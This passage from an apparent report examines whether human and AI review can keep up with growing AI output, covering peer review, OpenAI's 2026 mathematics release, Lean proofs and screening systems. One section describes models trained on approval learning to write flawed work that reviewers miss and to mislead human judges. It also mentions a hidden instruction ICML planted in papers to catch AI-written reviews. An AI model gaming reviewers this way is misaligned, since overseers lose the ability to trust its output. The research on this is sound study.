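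X had also published only 8.3% of real notes up to January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. The share of writers still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024. Since late 2025, X has used an additional model that lets it publish notes with fewer ratings.

A technical project could use the same formula to discount allies who always praise each other's work. Using it to decide whether a flaw is real would be riskier. If only the cryptographers in a pool can see that a proof is wrong, their ratings will differ from everyone else's, and the formula may treat their knowledge as a shared bias.

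### Checking that reviewers did the work

ICML caught reviewers who broke its rules by hiding an instruction in each paper for any AI model to include two phrases in its review, chosen at random from a list of 170,000. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one of about 53,000 reviews. But reviewers could avoid detection by rewriting the model's text, and the method was publicly known for most of the review period. For its 2027 conference, ICLR requires reviewers to file an initial report written without AI, which organisers can compare with the final review.

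Organisers can also plant errors and see who reports them. Medical journals have used planted errors to study reviewers as a group, but judging an individual takes more errors. If a careful reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing each error, missing one is almost no evidence of carelessness, and even a careful reviewer will miss ten in a row 3% of the time. Kim and colleagues cite a machine-learning conference where only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw, so using that flaw to identify lazy reviewers would have implicated nearly everyone.

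Easy errors make a better test of effort. If a careful reader notices each one 90% of the time, they would miss three in a row only once in a thousand times. But an AI model may find easy errors too. *Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) tests AI review systems on conference papers with planted logical contradictions and reports high detection rates for the best design. A volunteer who pastes every item into such a system could pass without reading anything.

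Planted errors won't expose a colluder who reviews everything carefully except an ally's papers. They also take up volunteers' time, and people may resent a test they never agreed to. In 2021 the Linux kernel project banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there sent it deliberately flawed patches to see whether reviewers would notice. Maintainers then had to recheck the university's earlier patches. A project that uses planted errors should tell volunteers in advance that some items will contain them, and make sure none of those items can be released.

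### Votes and demonstrations

All these defences try to keep dishonest people away from decisions. A project can also make decisions harder for them to win by requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority. Suppose 30% of a large pool is dishonest and the project draws three reviewers at random. Dishonest reviewers will have a majority 21.6% of the time, but all three will be dishonest only 2.7% of the time. With five reviewers, the figures are 16.3% and 0.2%.

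If the panel votes, a dishonest majority can approve bad work. If the project instead acts on any flaw that others can reproduce, one honest reviewer who finds it is enough. This reviewer still has to find the flaw, so the real difference depends on the detection rate. Suppose honest reviewers find a given flaw 30% of the time and object only if they find it, while dishonest ones always approve. The chance that the project stops the bad work is:

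| | Majority vote of three | Any reproducible flaw, three reviewers | Any reproducible flaw, ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 22% | 66% | 97% |
| 30% dishonest | 11% | 51% | 91% |

Dishonest reviewers halve the success rate of voting but lower that of a ten-person search for demonstrations by only six percentage points. Voting is weak here mostly because it requires two people to find the same flaw independently. A panel that discussed its findings before voting would do better if its honest members could persuade one another.

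The xz case shows the advantage of demonstrations over votes. Jia Tan had the authority to approve releases, so a vote between the project's two maintainers could at best have tied. Freund had no position in the project, but other people could check his evidence, and Linux distributions withdrew the affected versions within days.

Requiring a demonstration also makes sabotage harder, because a rival can't demonstrate a flaw that doesn't exist. But rivals can still report trivial flaws, and so can thousands of strangers with AI tools. Most of the findings in Anthropic's batch for curl, for example, were real but minor. Somebody still has to judge which flaws matter, and the rule was meant to avoid that kind of judgment. A demonstration also can't show whether a paper is important or a program is well designed.

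### Authors trained to pass review

An AI author can produce the effects of gaming without anyone intending it. Suppose each flawed patch has one flaw, and each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding it if it is easy to find and a 2% chance if it is hard. Five independent reviewers will pass 3% of the patches with easy flaws and 90% of those with hard ones. Training that rewards a model for every patch that passes will therefore reward a patch with a hard flaw about 29 times as often as one with an easy flaw. The model may learn to write correct code, which passes even more often, but where that is difficult, it can also earn rewards by making errors that reviewers tend to miss.

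There is some evidence that AI work can look right when it isn't. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports that AI-made papers with no real experiments behind them have received favourable ratings. This shows that such papers can pass, but not that rewarding a model for passing would lead it to write them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training more directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with rewards based on human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. Experts with more time might have done better. But some of the trained model's faulty programs passed every test the participants wrote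 for them, and its code had become harder to read.

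## The test in mathematics, autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which an internal AI model attempted 372 unsolved mathematical problems. The company put them on GitHub instead of submitting them to journals, so no editor asked anyone to check them. The release was probably the largest trial so far of leaving a community of experts to check AI output.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI published results on 372 of them, and the manuscripts gave full solutions to 63% of those and solved special cases of another 27%. The average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

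Checking takes far longer. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a post on the blog Proofs and Prompts, collects mathematicians' first responses. One of the mathematicians, Henry Wilton, cared about at least thirteen of the problems and expected to need months to go through and digest those proofs.

### One wrong sign, three withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October, less than 24 hours after publishing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others.

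A wrong sign can ruin a proof that depends on two quantities cancelling. If the quantities are a and a rather than a and −a, they add up to 2a instead of zero, and every later step that needed the zero fails. The two dependent papers may have had no mistakes of their own, but they relied on a result that nobody had proved. Someone could have checked every line of them without finding the error, because it was in another manuscript. All three theorems may still be true, and someone may yet prove them another way.

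OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts within days. *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, lists repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and one outdated citation. Leech and colleagues consider this many repairs normal for frontier research.

If outsiders had found the sign error, that would count in favour of volunteer review. 金融界 quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who welcomed mathematicians' scrutiny, but it doesn't name who found the error. An outside reader, an OpenAI employee or another run of the model could have found it, so we can't credit the withdrawals to volunteers.

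Altogether, OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts, 2.4% of the release, in the first few days. Very few of the manuscripts can have had a careful reader by then, so this figure isn't an estimate of the error rate. More errors may well have been found since.

Some of the remaining papers also depend on one another. One of the most important is about Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The paper argues that no algorithm can. Its 62-page proof relies on two other papers from the same release, and no one had confirmed either of them when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October. If each of the three papers had an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole proof would have an 86% chance.

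Volunteers would therefore do best to start with the papers that others rely on, if they can tell which those are. An outside study, *What the Machine Invented* (2026), recorded these dependencies for each family of results. One family had nine linked manuscripts, although the main one did not rely on the others. The study also found a paper that credited a lemma, a minor result used in a larger proof, to another paper in the release when the lemma came from someone else's work.

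### Which results found readers

The result that drew the most attention was about the Riemann hypothesis. The zeros of the zeta function determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced, and the hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had only been able to exclude them from a thin region at the edge of the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that none of them has a real part above 7/8. It follows that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8).

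Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said a person who had done this would have won an "instant Fields Medal" (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, 2026). By 10 October, someone outside OpenAI had repeated the computer check of the proof, and a follow-up paper was out. Four other manuscripts in the release cite the result.

Specialists quickly looked through the lists for their fields. Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems in group theory on the list. Roman Sauer saw that the model had used one of Sauer's favourite techniques to solve two seemingly unrelated problems. But recognising a problem or a technique falls far short of checking a proof. Wilton had not yet read any of the papers in detail, and a quick look suggested that the quality of the writing varied wildly.

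Manuscripts that have had no readers are much harder to identify. GitHub doesn't record who has worked through a proof, and a reader who finds nothing wrong has little reason to announce it. Some manuscripts have almost certainly had no reader. If mathematicians completed 722 careful readings and chose the manuscripts at random, about 37% of the manuscripts would still have no reader. In practice people choose famous problems, so the share would be higher.

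Wilton objected that OpenAI had avoided journals and so made it impossible for the community to digest the results. A journal would at least have asked particular people to read each paper, and *Nature*'s open review trial suggests that few people would comment without being asked. OpenAI says it is exploring publishing venues run by mathematicians.

### How Lean divides the work

Part of the release needed much less reading, because it came with formal proofs. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one. OpenAI's proofs are in Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs.

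To see what Lean checks, take the ternary Goldbach conjecture, that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. In slightly simplified Lean, the statement is:

`∀ n : ℕ, n > 5 → Odd n → ∃ p q r, Prime p ∧ Prime q ∧ Prime r ∧ n = p + q + r`

This means that for every odd natural number n greater than 5, there are primes p, q and r that add up to n. The author then supplies a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. The check is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof, and however persuasive the explanation is. A wrong sign that broke the argument would make the check fail.

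A Lean proof can still have gaps. An author can write `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean will provisionally accept the step and everything built on it. The command `native_decide` relies on the compiler for part of the checking, and the compiler is a much larger program that might contain an error. Both are easy to search for. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the main files in one release of ten results contained neither and used only Lean's three standard axioms.

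The kernel can't check whether the statement means what the author intended. If someone left out "Prime r" above, the theorem would be trivial, because p and q could both be 2 and r could be n − 4. Lean would accept the proof, since it correctly proves the statement as written. A mathematician has to notice that the statement is no longer Goldbach's conjecture.

This leaves people with far less to check. The result on zeta zeros takes up 199 pages, but Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement is nine lines long. The statement uses the standard definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so there is little room for error or trickery. Other statements need new definitions, which readers also have to check.

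Confirming that formal statements match the original problems is an unusually good job for volunteers, because the text is short, anyone can read it, and the work doesn't take months. If ten people read a statement independently and each had a 50% chance of noticing a wrong definition, they would all miss it only about once in a thousand times. But as of 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had done this for the statements in the release. *What the Machine Invented* later judged several of them faithful, but it didn't run the Lean files itself.

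Readers can also test a definition by trying special cases, because a wrong definition often gives an absurd answer for a simple example. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes an audit in which an AI model compared Lean statements with the papers they came from. The instructions suggested this kind of test.

Such mistakes happen. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks that Meta presented in May 2026 were riddled with errors. *Transformation* links to a discussion on the Lean community's public chat, so outside experts seem to examine this kind of work when it interests them.

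### How much of the release had formal proofs

Accounts differ widely on how much of the release OpenAI had formalised. On 8 October, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) put the number at 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. A day later, Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, gave 300 main results among the 719 remaining manuscripts, or 42%. Quanta Magazine wrote in November that about a third of the results came with formal proofs.

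Some of the disagreement may come from whether people counted manuscripts or problems. Many problems have more than one manuscript, and 162 would be 44% of the 372 problems. OpenAI was still adding formal proofs and had promised more, so the share has probably risen since. Even on the highest count, 419 manuscripts lacked formal proofs on 9 October and needed a human reader.

When a theorem has a complete Lean proof of the right statement, further refereeing would add almost nothing to our confidence in it, so it no longer matters much that a human reviewer may have only a small chance of noticing a subtle error. Reviewing is difficult for volunteers mainly when a result has no such proof.

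*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis about six weeks later, on 20 November. The proof consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean written with Claude. Nobody could read that much code, but within a day dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own computers, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative jointly certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

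Dozens of people rebuilt the proof, which took a computer and some patience but no understanding of number theory. Only the statement needed expert judgment, and it was short enough for a few specialists to check. The proof was also a single famous result that reached everyone at once, whereas in October the same community had hundreds of results to deal with.

Some referees now expect authors to do the formal checking. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* is by a forensic psychiatrist who sent a long paper to a number theory journal. The referee advised formalising the argument with AI coding agents and making the formal proof public before submitting it anywhere. The author had never written Lean code but followed the advice.

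This resembles the rule that people who report a security flaw must include a way to reproduce it. It saves the reviewer's time without turning away outsiders, if they can afford the AI tools. A formal proof is also a better test than a reproduction, because it settles the question it was meant to settle, whereas a crash can be real and still unimportant. A journal editor would still have to decide whether the theorem was worth publishing.

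### A literature that experts had relied on

Formal checking can also show what human reviewers missed. Finite groups describe the symmetries of objects, and the simple ones are the building blocks of all the others, much as primes are for whole numbers. The classification of finite simple groups lists them all. Mathematicians wrote its proof over many years and tens of thousands of pages, and no one had fully understood it.

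In the autumn of 2026, the start-up Axiom Math announced that its AI had formalised the whole proof. In the process, the AI found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable, according to Quanta Magazine. Independent experts, including Mathlib Initiative director Johan Commelin, said they were satisfied with the formalisation.

The referees and later readers of those papers had missed the errors, which fits the low detection rates in the planted-error experiments. But none of the errors invalidated the theorem. Mathematicians had used the classification for decades, and someone might have discovered a serious mistake by reaching a contradiction or finding a group that wasn't on the list. Specialists who needed a result for their own work also had a strong reason to check it.

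A literature that experts have relied on for decades has already lost many of its worst errors. OpenAI's new AI proofs haven't had that kind of use, so we can't assume that their errors will be as harmless as the ones that remain in the older literature.

The proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture shows how slow the old process could be. Harald Helfgott announced it in 2013, had to fix several problems, and ended up with more than 500 pages. News of a formal verification came on 10 November 2026. Probably few people were both able and willing to check such a long argument by hand.

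### Understanding what the machine has proved

Mathematicians want a proof to help them understand a theorem, as well as show that it is true. In September, before the release, the mathematician Henry Cohn wrote a guest post on Terence Tao's blog titled *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*. Cohn (2026) argues that mathematics aims at understanding, and that an answer nobody understands is barely progress. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean the extra work that a quick, messy solution leaves for later.

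Cohn thinks current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. Their proofs may be correct and contain important new ideas, but they are often cryptic, badly motivated and full of unnecessary calculation. Working through one can be slow and extremely unpleasant. Whoever does it also gets less credit than the person who solved the problem, even if they understand it better.

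Lean doesn't solve this problem for volunteer review. If mathematicians get little credit for working through someone else's proof, few will choose to do it, especially when the proof is badly written and hundreds more are waiting. Cohn expects the customs about credit to change, perhaps quickly. The replication teams in economics, whose volunteers earn co-authorship, are one model.

Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, argues that the profession developed when proofs were scarce, so solving a problem was a fair sign of a lasting contribution. Now that proofs are becoming abundant, Tao argues, pursuing more solutions for their own sake can do harm. Faisal (2026), in *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'*, reports that on a podcast in late November, Tao compared the AI companies' proofs to toxic waste that they release after minimal cleaning. Tao is still positive about AI in general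 and would like to see large teams of people and AI systems work together.

### Welcome and refusal

Many mathematicians were impressed, and some were enthusiastic. Tim Santens had considered the zeta result "complete science fiction". Sauer was stunned and concluded that mathematicians should greatly expand their idea of what they do instead of retreating to whatever AI can't yet do. Nicholas Williams welcomed the new facts but regretted the end of a time when solving problems set mathematicians apart. Henry Bradford worried that bright young people might no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft. In an earlier survey, early-career mathematicians had said they were less likely to stay in the field.

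Organised opposition had already begun. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, which Tao (2026) reproduces in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that companies harm mathematics by using such problems as a benchmark.

The following day, a new organisation, the Association for Human Mathematics (2026), introduced itself on the Proofs and Prompts blog. It asks members to promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-written text. They can also promise not to use AI in their core mathematical work. By 21 October it had 1,008 members, 654 of whom did their research without AI, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026).

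The association responded to the release within a day. AHM's *Statements* (2026) points out that mathematicians hadn't asked for this work, calls the release "a demonstration of power", and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. 金融界 reports that Tao shared the statement.

The association also disputes OpenAI's account of the advice it received. OpenAI says it consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study and drew on its recommendations. According to the association, the group began its first statement by advising companies not to test advanced problems on internal models at all. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI followed the group's advice on how to publish results but not its advice against such testing.

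The boycott could reduce the number of mathematicians willing to review for OpenAI, though a thousand people are a small part of the profession. Reading an OpenAI manuscript doesn't break either of the association's main promises, but someone who checks the company's proofs for free is arguably working for it. Volunteers on Wikipedia or in an open-source project usually share the project's aims, but many of the mathematicians best able to check these proofs think OpenAI is damaging their subject, and they can decline to help.

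### Paying for the work

On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort, in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic, to help mathematicians deal with the rise of AI. Euronews' *OpenAI tries to solve mathematician backlash problem by pledging $5 million* (2026) reports that OpenAI pledged $5 million to the foundation. When it released the manuscripts, OpenAI had also promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI.

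These payments suggest the companies don't expect goodwill alone to get the work done. They could help with the problem Cohn describes, because a grant or a paid semester gives people a reason to explain someone else's proof. If all $15 million went to readers at $100 an hour, it would buy 150,000 hours, or a little over 200 for each of the 722 manuscripts. The effort has wider aims, so the manuscripts will get much less. Still, the sum is large enough that money may be less of an obstacle than finding specialists who can follow the proofs and have time to read them.

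Funding could also change who chooses what to check. Volunteers tend to pick famous problems, but a funder could pay someone to read an obscure paper that three others depend on. It would be better for the foundation to choose than for OpenAI, which has an interest in which errors come to light. Some members of the association may refuse the money because part of it comes from AI companies.

Paid reading could also draw mathematicians away from ordinary peer review, which they do without pay. If AI companies pay well for reading their models' proofs, a specialist with ten free hours may spend them on those and turn down a colleague's paper, and few journals could afford to match the offer. Payment showed no sign of reducing reviewers' goodwill in the journal trials, but those trials paid people for the kind of work they had already been doing for free, rather than for something that competed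 with it.

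## Whether review can keep pace with AI output

Suppose an AI system writes 100 patches a month. Automatic tests can settle whether 20 of them are sound, and people have time to review 40 of the rest, so 60% are checked. If the system then writes 200 patches a month and people have no more time to review them, the tests settle 40 and people still review 40, so the share checked falls to 40%.

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, uses these percentages to illustrate a general formula. If machines can check a share m of all items, and people have time for a fraction c of the rest, the share checked is

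m + (1 − m) × c

Each doubling of output halves c, so another doubling would lower the share checked to 30%, and further doublings would bring it closer to 20%. Better automatic checks settle more items, and people can then review a larger share of the rest. If the tests could settle 60% of the 200 patches, people could still review half of the remaining 80, bringing the share checked to 80%. If m reached 100%, everything would be checked however much output grew. Mathematics with Lean proofs comes close, although people still have to read the statements.

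The formula doesn't measure how good the checks are. Gan found that the ICLR conference has maintained about four reviews per paper since 2021, but that since 2022 reviews have become shorter and reviewers less confident. A conference can require its authors to review, so that each new author adds a reviewer. But an author who uses AI to write three papers instead of one doesn't have more time to review.

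Journals depend more on reviewers' goodwill. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reports that submissions rose by about 20% at Elsevier in 2025 and by more than 30% at Springer Nature, whereas scientific publishing grew by about 4–6% a year for much of the twentieth century. On one large submission system, invitations to review more than doubled over eight years, while the share accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. The number of accepted invitations probably didn't fall, but editors had to send about twice as many to get each reviewer.

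Unchecked work can also make later checking harder. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) uses the term "verification debt" for the checking still to be done when people have already built on an AI result. If the result turns out to be wrong, someone has to recheck everything that relied on it.

The number of capable reviewers could also shrink, but only after a delay. Gan suggests that people learn to judge work by doing it, so if AI takes over junior jobs, fewer people will become experienced reviewers. Suppose a field has 1,000 experienced reviewers, 3.3% leave each year, and just enough juniors qualify to replace them. If half as many juniors enter the field, the total won't change until the missing juniors would have qualified. Ten years after that, it will be about 860, and it will keep falling toward 500. Gan hasn't tested this prediction, and a steady number of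 reviewers today wouldn't disprove it.

### Why reviewers might withdraw

Achim's model of peer review shows how making research easier to produce could reduce the supply of reviewers, even if editors make the best possible decisions. In the model, researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only its scope (how much it attempts). Broad papers take more effort to produce, especially for weaker researchers. The editor decides in advance how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope. Reviewers are volunteers who give more time when they expect each hour of reviewing to establish more scientific value.

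When research takes a lot of work, an editor can use a paper's scope to help tell strong work from weak. Suppose any researcher would work up to six months to get a thorough review. A paper broad enough to get one takes a strong researcher three months and a weak one twelve, so weak researchers won't try. If AI makes the work four times faster, a weak researcher needs only three months, and trying becomes worthwhile. To deter weak researchers again, the editor would have to demand papers more than twice as broad, and reviewers would have to read them.

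As papers become easier to produce, distinguishing strong ones from weak ones eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite pool can supply. The editor then has to treat strong and weak papers more alike, so reviewers spend more of their time on weak ones. Each hour of review produces less verified knowledge, and reviewers offer fewer hours. Achim proves that beyond some level of technology, neither review capacity nor verified knowledge can rise, and both may fall. They may level off if the editor stops trying to tell papers apart. If editors could observe quality directly, better technology would never reduce either one.

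The proof applies to a simplified journal and doesn't show when a real one would reach the threshold. Its assumption about reviewers has some support. In a survey Achim cites, a paper's expected contribution was among the main reasons for agreeing to review. There is also evidence that AI makes quality harder to judge. Among manuscripts written with AI help, those with more sophisticated writing were less likely to be published, the reverse of the pattern in other manuscripts.

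However, the model treats each researcher's underlying quality as fixed, and AI may improve weak work as well as make it easier to produce. At curl, the share of reports describing real problems rose as AI models improved, and so many reports were good that the maintainers had too much to triage.

Achim's remedies are faster checking, better screening before review, and submission fees that rise with a paper's scope. In a version of the model with two kinds of researcher, a fee can fully solve the editor's problem once papers are easy enough to produce. In practice, a fee would also turn away people who can't afford it.

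### Limiting what enters review

Adding reviewers gains little time when output grows by a constant percentage each year. *Flow-by-Flow* defines the load on reviewers as the number of submissions multiplied by the hours each one needs. If this load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers once would let them keep up for only 2.6 more years. Even permanently cutting the load by 95% would add only 11.4 years.

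Slowing the growth of the review load has a more lasting effect. If reviewers start with twice the capacity they need, they fall behind after 2.6 years if the load grows 30% a year, and after 5.0 years if it grows 15%. They never fall behind if the load stops growing, or if the pool of reviewers grows as fast as the load, but even English Wikipedia's pool of active editors stopped growing in 2007.

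*Flow-by-Flow* proposes that institutions cap the load they admit to review. An institution would score each submission by features it can count, such as pages and references, because judging the content first would take up the time the cap is supposed to save. A patent application with fifty claims and 120 pages would use up much more of the allowance than one with three claims and ten pages. In one version, people who want to submit more than the cap allows have to wait, and the wait applies to the person, so opening another account doesn't help.

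In simulations, the cap delayed overload by a median of three years compared with improving supervision alone. The simulations relied on assumed rather than measured growth rates, and most showed no advantage if the cap's effect on the load wore off within about six years. Some institutions already use simpler limits. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month.

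A cap protects reviewers from overload but leaves the waiting work unchecked. A cap also needs an institution that can keep unreviewed work out of use. A patent office can do this because an application has no force until an examiner grants it. But OpenAI could publish 722 manuscripts on GitHub without any journal's permission, and a company can run AI-written code on its own servers without showing it to anyone.

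### Checking a random sample

Sampling avoids the problem of volume, because the number of items reviewers must check to estimate the flaw rate hardly depends on how much the AI system produces. If 1% of items are flawed, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes no flawed items is about 5% (0.99^300). So if careful reviewers find no flaws in such a sample, we can be 95% confident that the flaw rate is below about 1%.

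This assumes that reviewers notice every flaw. If they catch only half, the same result shows only that the flaw rate is below about 2%. If they have only a 2% chance of catching each flaw, as with the hard flaws in earlier examples, a clean sample can't rule out a flaw in half of the items.

Much lower flaw rates take far more reading to confirm. The table assumes half an hour per item and reviewers who miss nothing:

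| To show that the flaw rate is below | Clean items needed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 150,000 |

Thirty volunteers could do the first of these checks in five hours each. The last would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work, and twice that if reviewers caught only half of the flaws. Sampling is therefore good for measuring common faults but can't rule out rare disasters. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a system that writes a million patches a year would produce ten disastrous ones, and a sample of 300 would miss all of them 99.7% of the time.

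Reviewers can narrow the gap if they know where the worst flaws are likely to be. If only 1,000 of the million patches affect how a program handles passwords, and reviewers find no flaws in a random sample of 300 of them, the flaw rate in that group is probably below about 1%. This doesn't help with dangers nobody has thought of.

The organiser has to choose the items, because volunteers who pick their own will favour famous or interesting ones. The estimate applies only to the system that produced the sample, so reviewers need a new sample when a company replaces its model. Frequent releases therefore increase their work even if the amount of output stays the same.

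### Letting AI screen first

Another way to save reviewers' time is to have AI read everything first and reject what is clearly wrong. The screen can let bad work through, which wastes reviewers' time, or reject good work, which people may never see. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) consider the loss of good work more serious, because correct solutions to hard problems are rare. They limit the share of correct solutions that the screen may reject, for example to 5%, and try to reject as many wrong solutions as possible within that limit.

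A simple way to screen a solution is to ask a model many times whether the solution is correct and count the votes. In tests from the paper that introduces OSVerify, more votes helped only up to a point. The OSVerify system separates looking for errors from deciding whether they are real.

The part of OSVerify that proposes errors reads the whole solution, then splits it into halves, quarters and smaller pieces, and looks for possible mistakes in each. The part that validates them receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error. It decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it invalidates the solution. OSVerify repeats this judgment to estimate how likely each proposed error is to invalidate the solution. It rejects the solution if the highest estimate reaches a set threshold.

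The separation helps because checking a specific objection is easier than searching a whole proof for mistakes. When one model judged whole solutions to research problems, it gave a wrong solution a worse score than a correct one in 68% of comparisons. When it judged individual proposed errors, it distinguished a fatal error from a harmless or imaginary one in 90% of such comparisons.

Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on mathematical problems with known solutions, which they withheld from the screen. The table gives the share of wrong solutions that would still have reached human reviewers when the screen could reject at most 5% of correct ones:

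| Problems | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| H2V | 31% | 15% | 17% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 64% | 42% | 38% |

On average, OSVerify left reviewers with 46% fewer wrong solutions than voting did. Extra training for the part that validates errors raised the reduction to 57%, but made results on H2V slightly worse.

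Suppose 5% of an AI system's attempted solutions are correct. Without a screen, experts would read 20 attempts for each correct one. At the rates for research problems, voting would reduce that to 13.8, OSVerify to 9.4, and the version with extra training to 8.5. With the best of these screens, AI output could double, but not quadruple, without experts having to read more than they would with no screen.

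Nie and colleagues used weak models to imitate problems too hard for the screen to solve, so stronger models may do better on the same problems. But a project also has to know how strict to make its screen. It could test the screen on 59 solutions known to be correct. If all of them pass, the project can be 95% confident that the screen rejects fewer than 5% of correct solutions. If only 5% of attempts are correct, experts might have to read about 1,200 attempts to find those 59.

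OSVerify also found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Nie and colleagues say the company's internal models had overlooked these mistakes, but we don't know how many OSVerify missed. As part of a larger AI system, it helped resolve three open conjectures in the Langlands program, a central area of modern mathematics, and human experts confirmed the proofs.

Screening also changes which flaws are left for reviewers to find. Suppose 100 wrong patches have one flaw each, 50 of them easy to find and 50 hard, and the screen catches 90% of the easy flaws and 20% of the hard ones. Reviewers then receive 5 patches with easy flaws and 40 with hard ones. If a reviewer finds half of the easy flaws and 2% of the hard ones, their average detection rate drops from 26% to 7%. Screening and review together still work better than review alone, because about 42 wrong patches get through instead of 74.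 But reviewers will rarely find a flaw, and may conclude that the remaining patches are safe.

### What AI reviewers find

AI can also write reviews for people to use alongside their own. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested how good such reviews are in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from three AI models. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

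On a measure combining all three, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About 26% of the issues they raised were not mentioned by any human reviewer of the paper.

The AI reviewers also repeated one another far more than the human reviewers did, with an overlap of 21% between two AI reviewers and 3% between two human ones. Part of this gap may come from the instructions, which limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms, while human reviewers averaged nearly nine and so had more room for unusual points. Still, the gap fits the evidence that models share blind spots, and Kim and colleagues expect an all-AI panel to offer less varied criticism.

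The study found 16 weaknesses that recurred in the AI reviews but not in the human ones. The most common causes of incorrect criticisms were ignorance of a subfield's usual methods, losing track of details across long papers and their supplements, and treating minor problems as serious. The models tested are about a year old, and newer ones may have fewer of these weaknesses. The study had no planted errors, so it measured the quality of the criticisms but not how many flaws the reviewers missed.

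### Combining human and AI judgment

If people and AI make different mistakes, a project could give each item to whichever is more likely to judge it correctly. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind by checking whether 1,918 sentences from an AI model's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote of human raters judged 80.6% correctly.

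The fact-checker had low confidence on 280 of the sentences. It was right on 60.5% of these, while the human majority was right on 71.3%. Sending only these sentences to people produced about 30 more correct verdicts and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. People rated only 15% of the sentences, so a project with limited human time could cover almost seven times as many as it could if people rated every one.

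Jain and colleagues then gave the raters help from the same AI fact-checker. When they saw only its search results and quotations from sources, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. When they also saw its reasoning and verdicts, they did better on sentences it had judged correctly but worse than unaided raters on those it had misjudged. As the raters improved with practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

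Later tests on more varied tasks were less successful. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers could have added no more than 8.9 points.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, which included factual questions and records of AI agents that might have acted unsafely. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and an AI model was right 65.3% of the time. Someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time. But across 260 combinations of data and methods, even the best rule for choosing between them was slightly less accurate on average than relying on the more accurate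 of the two.

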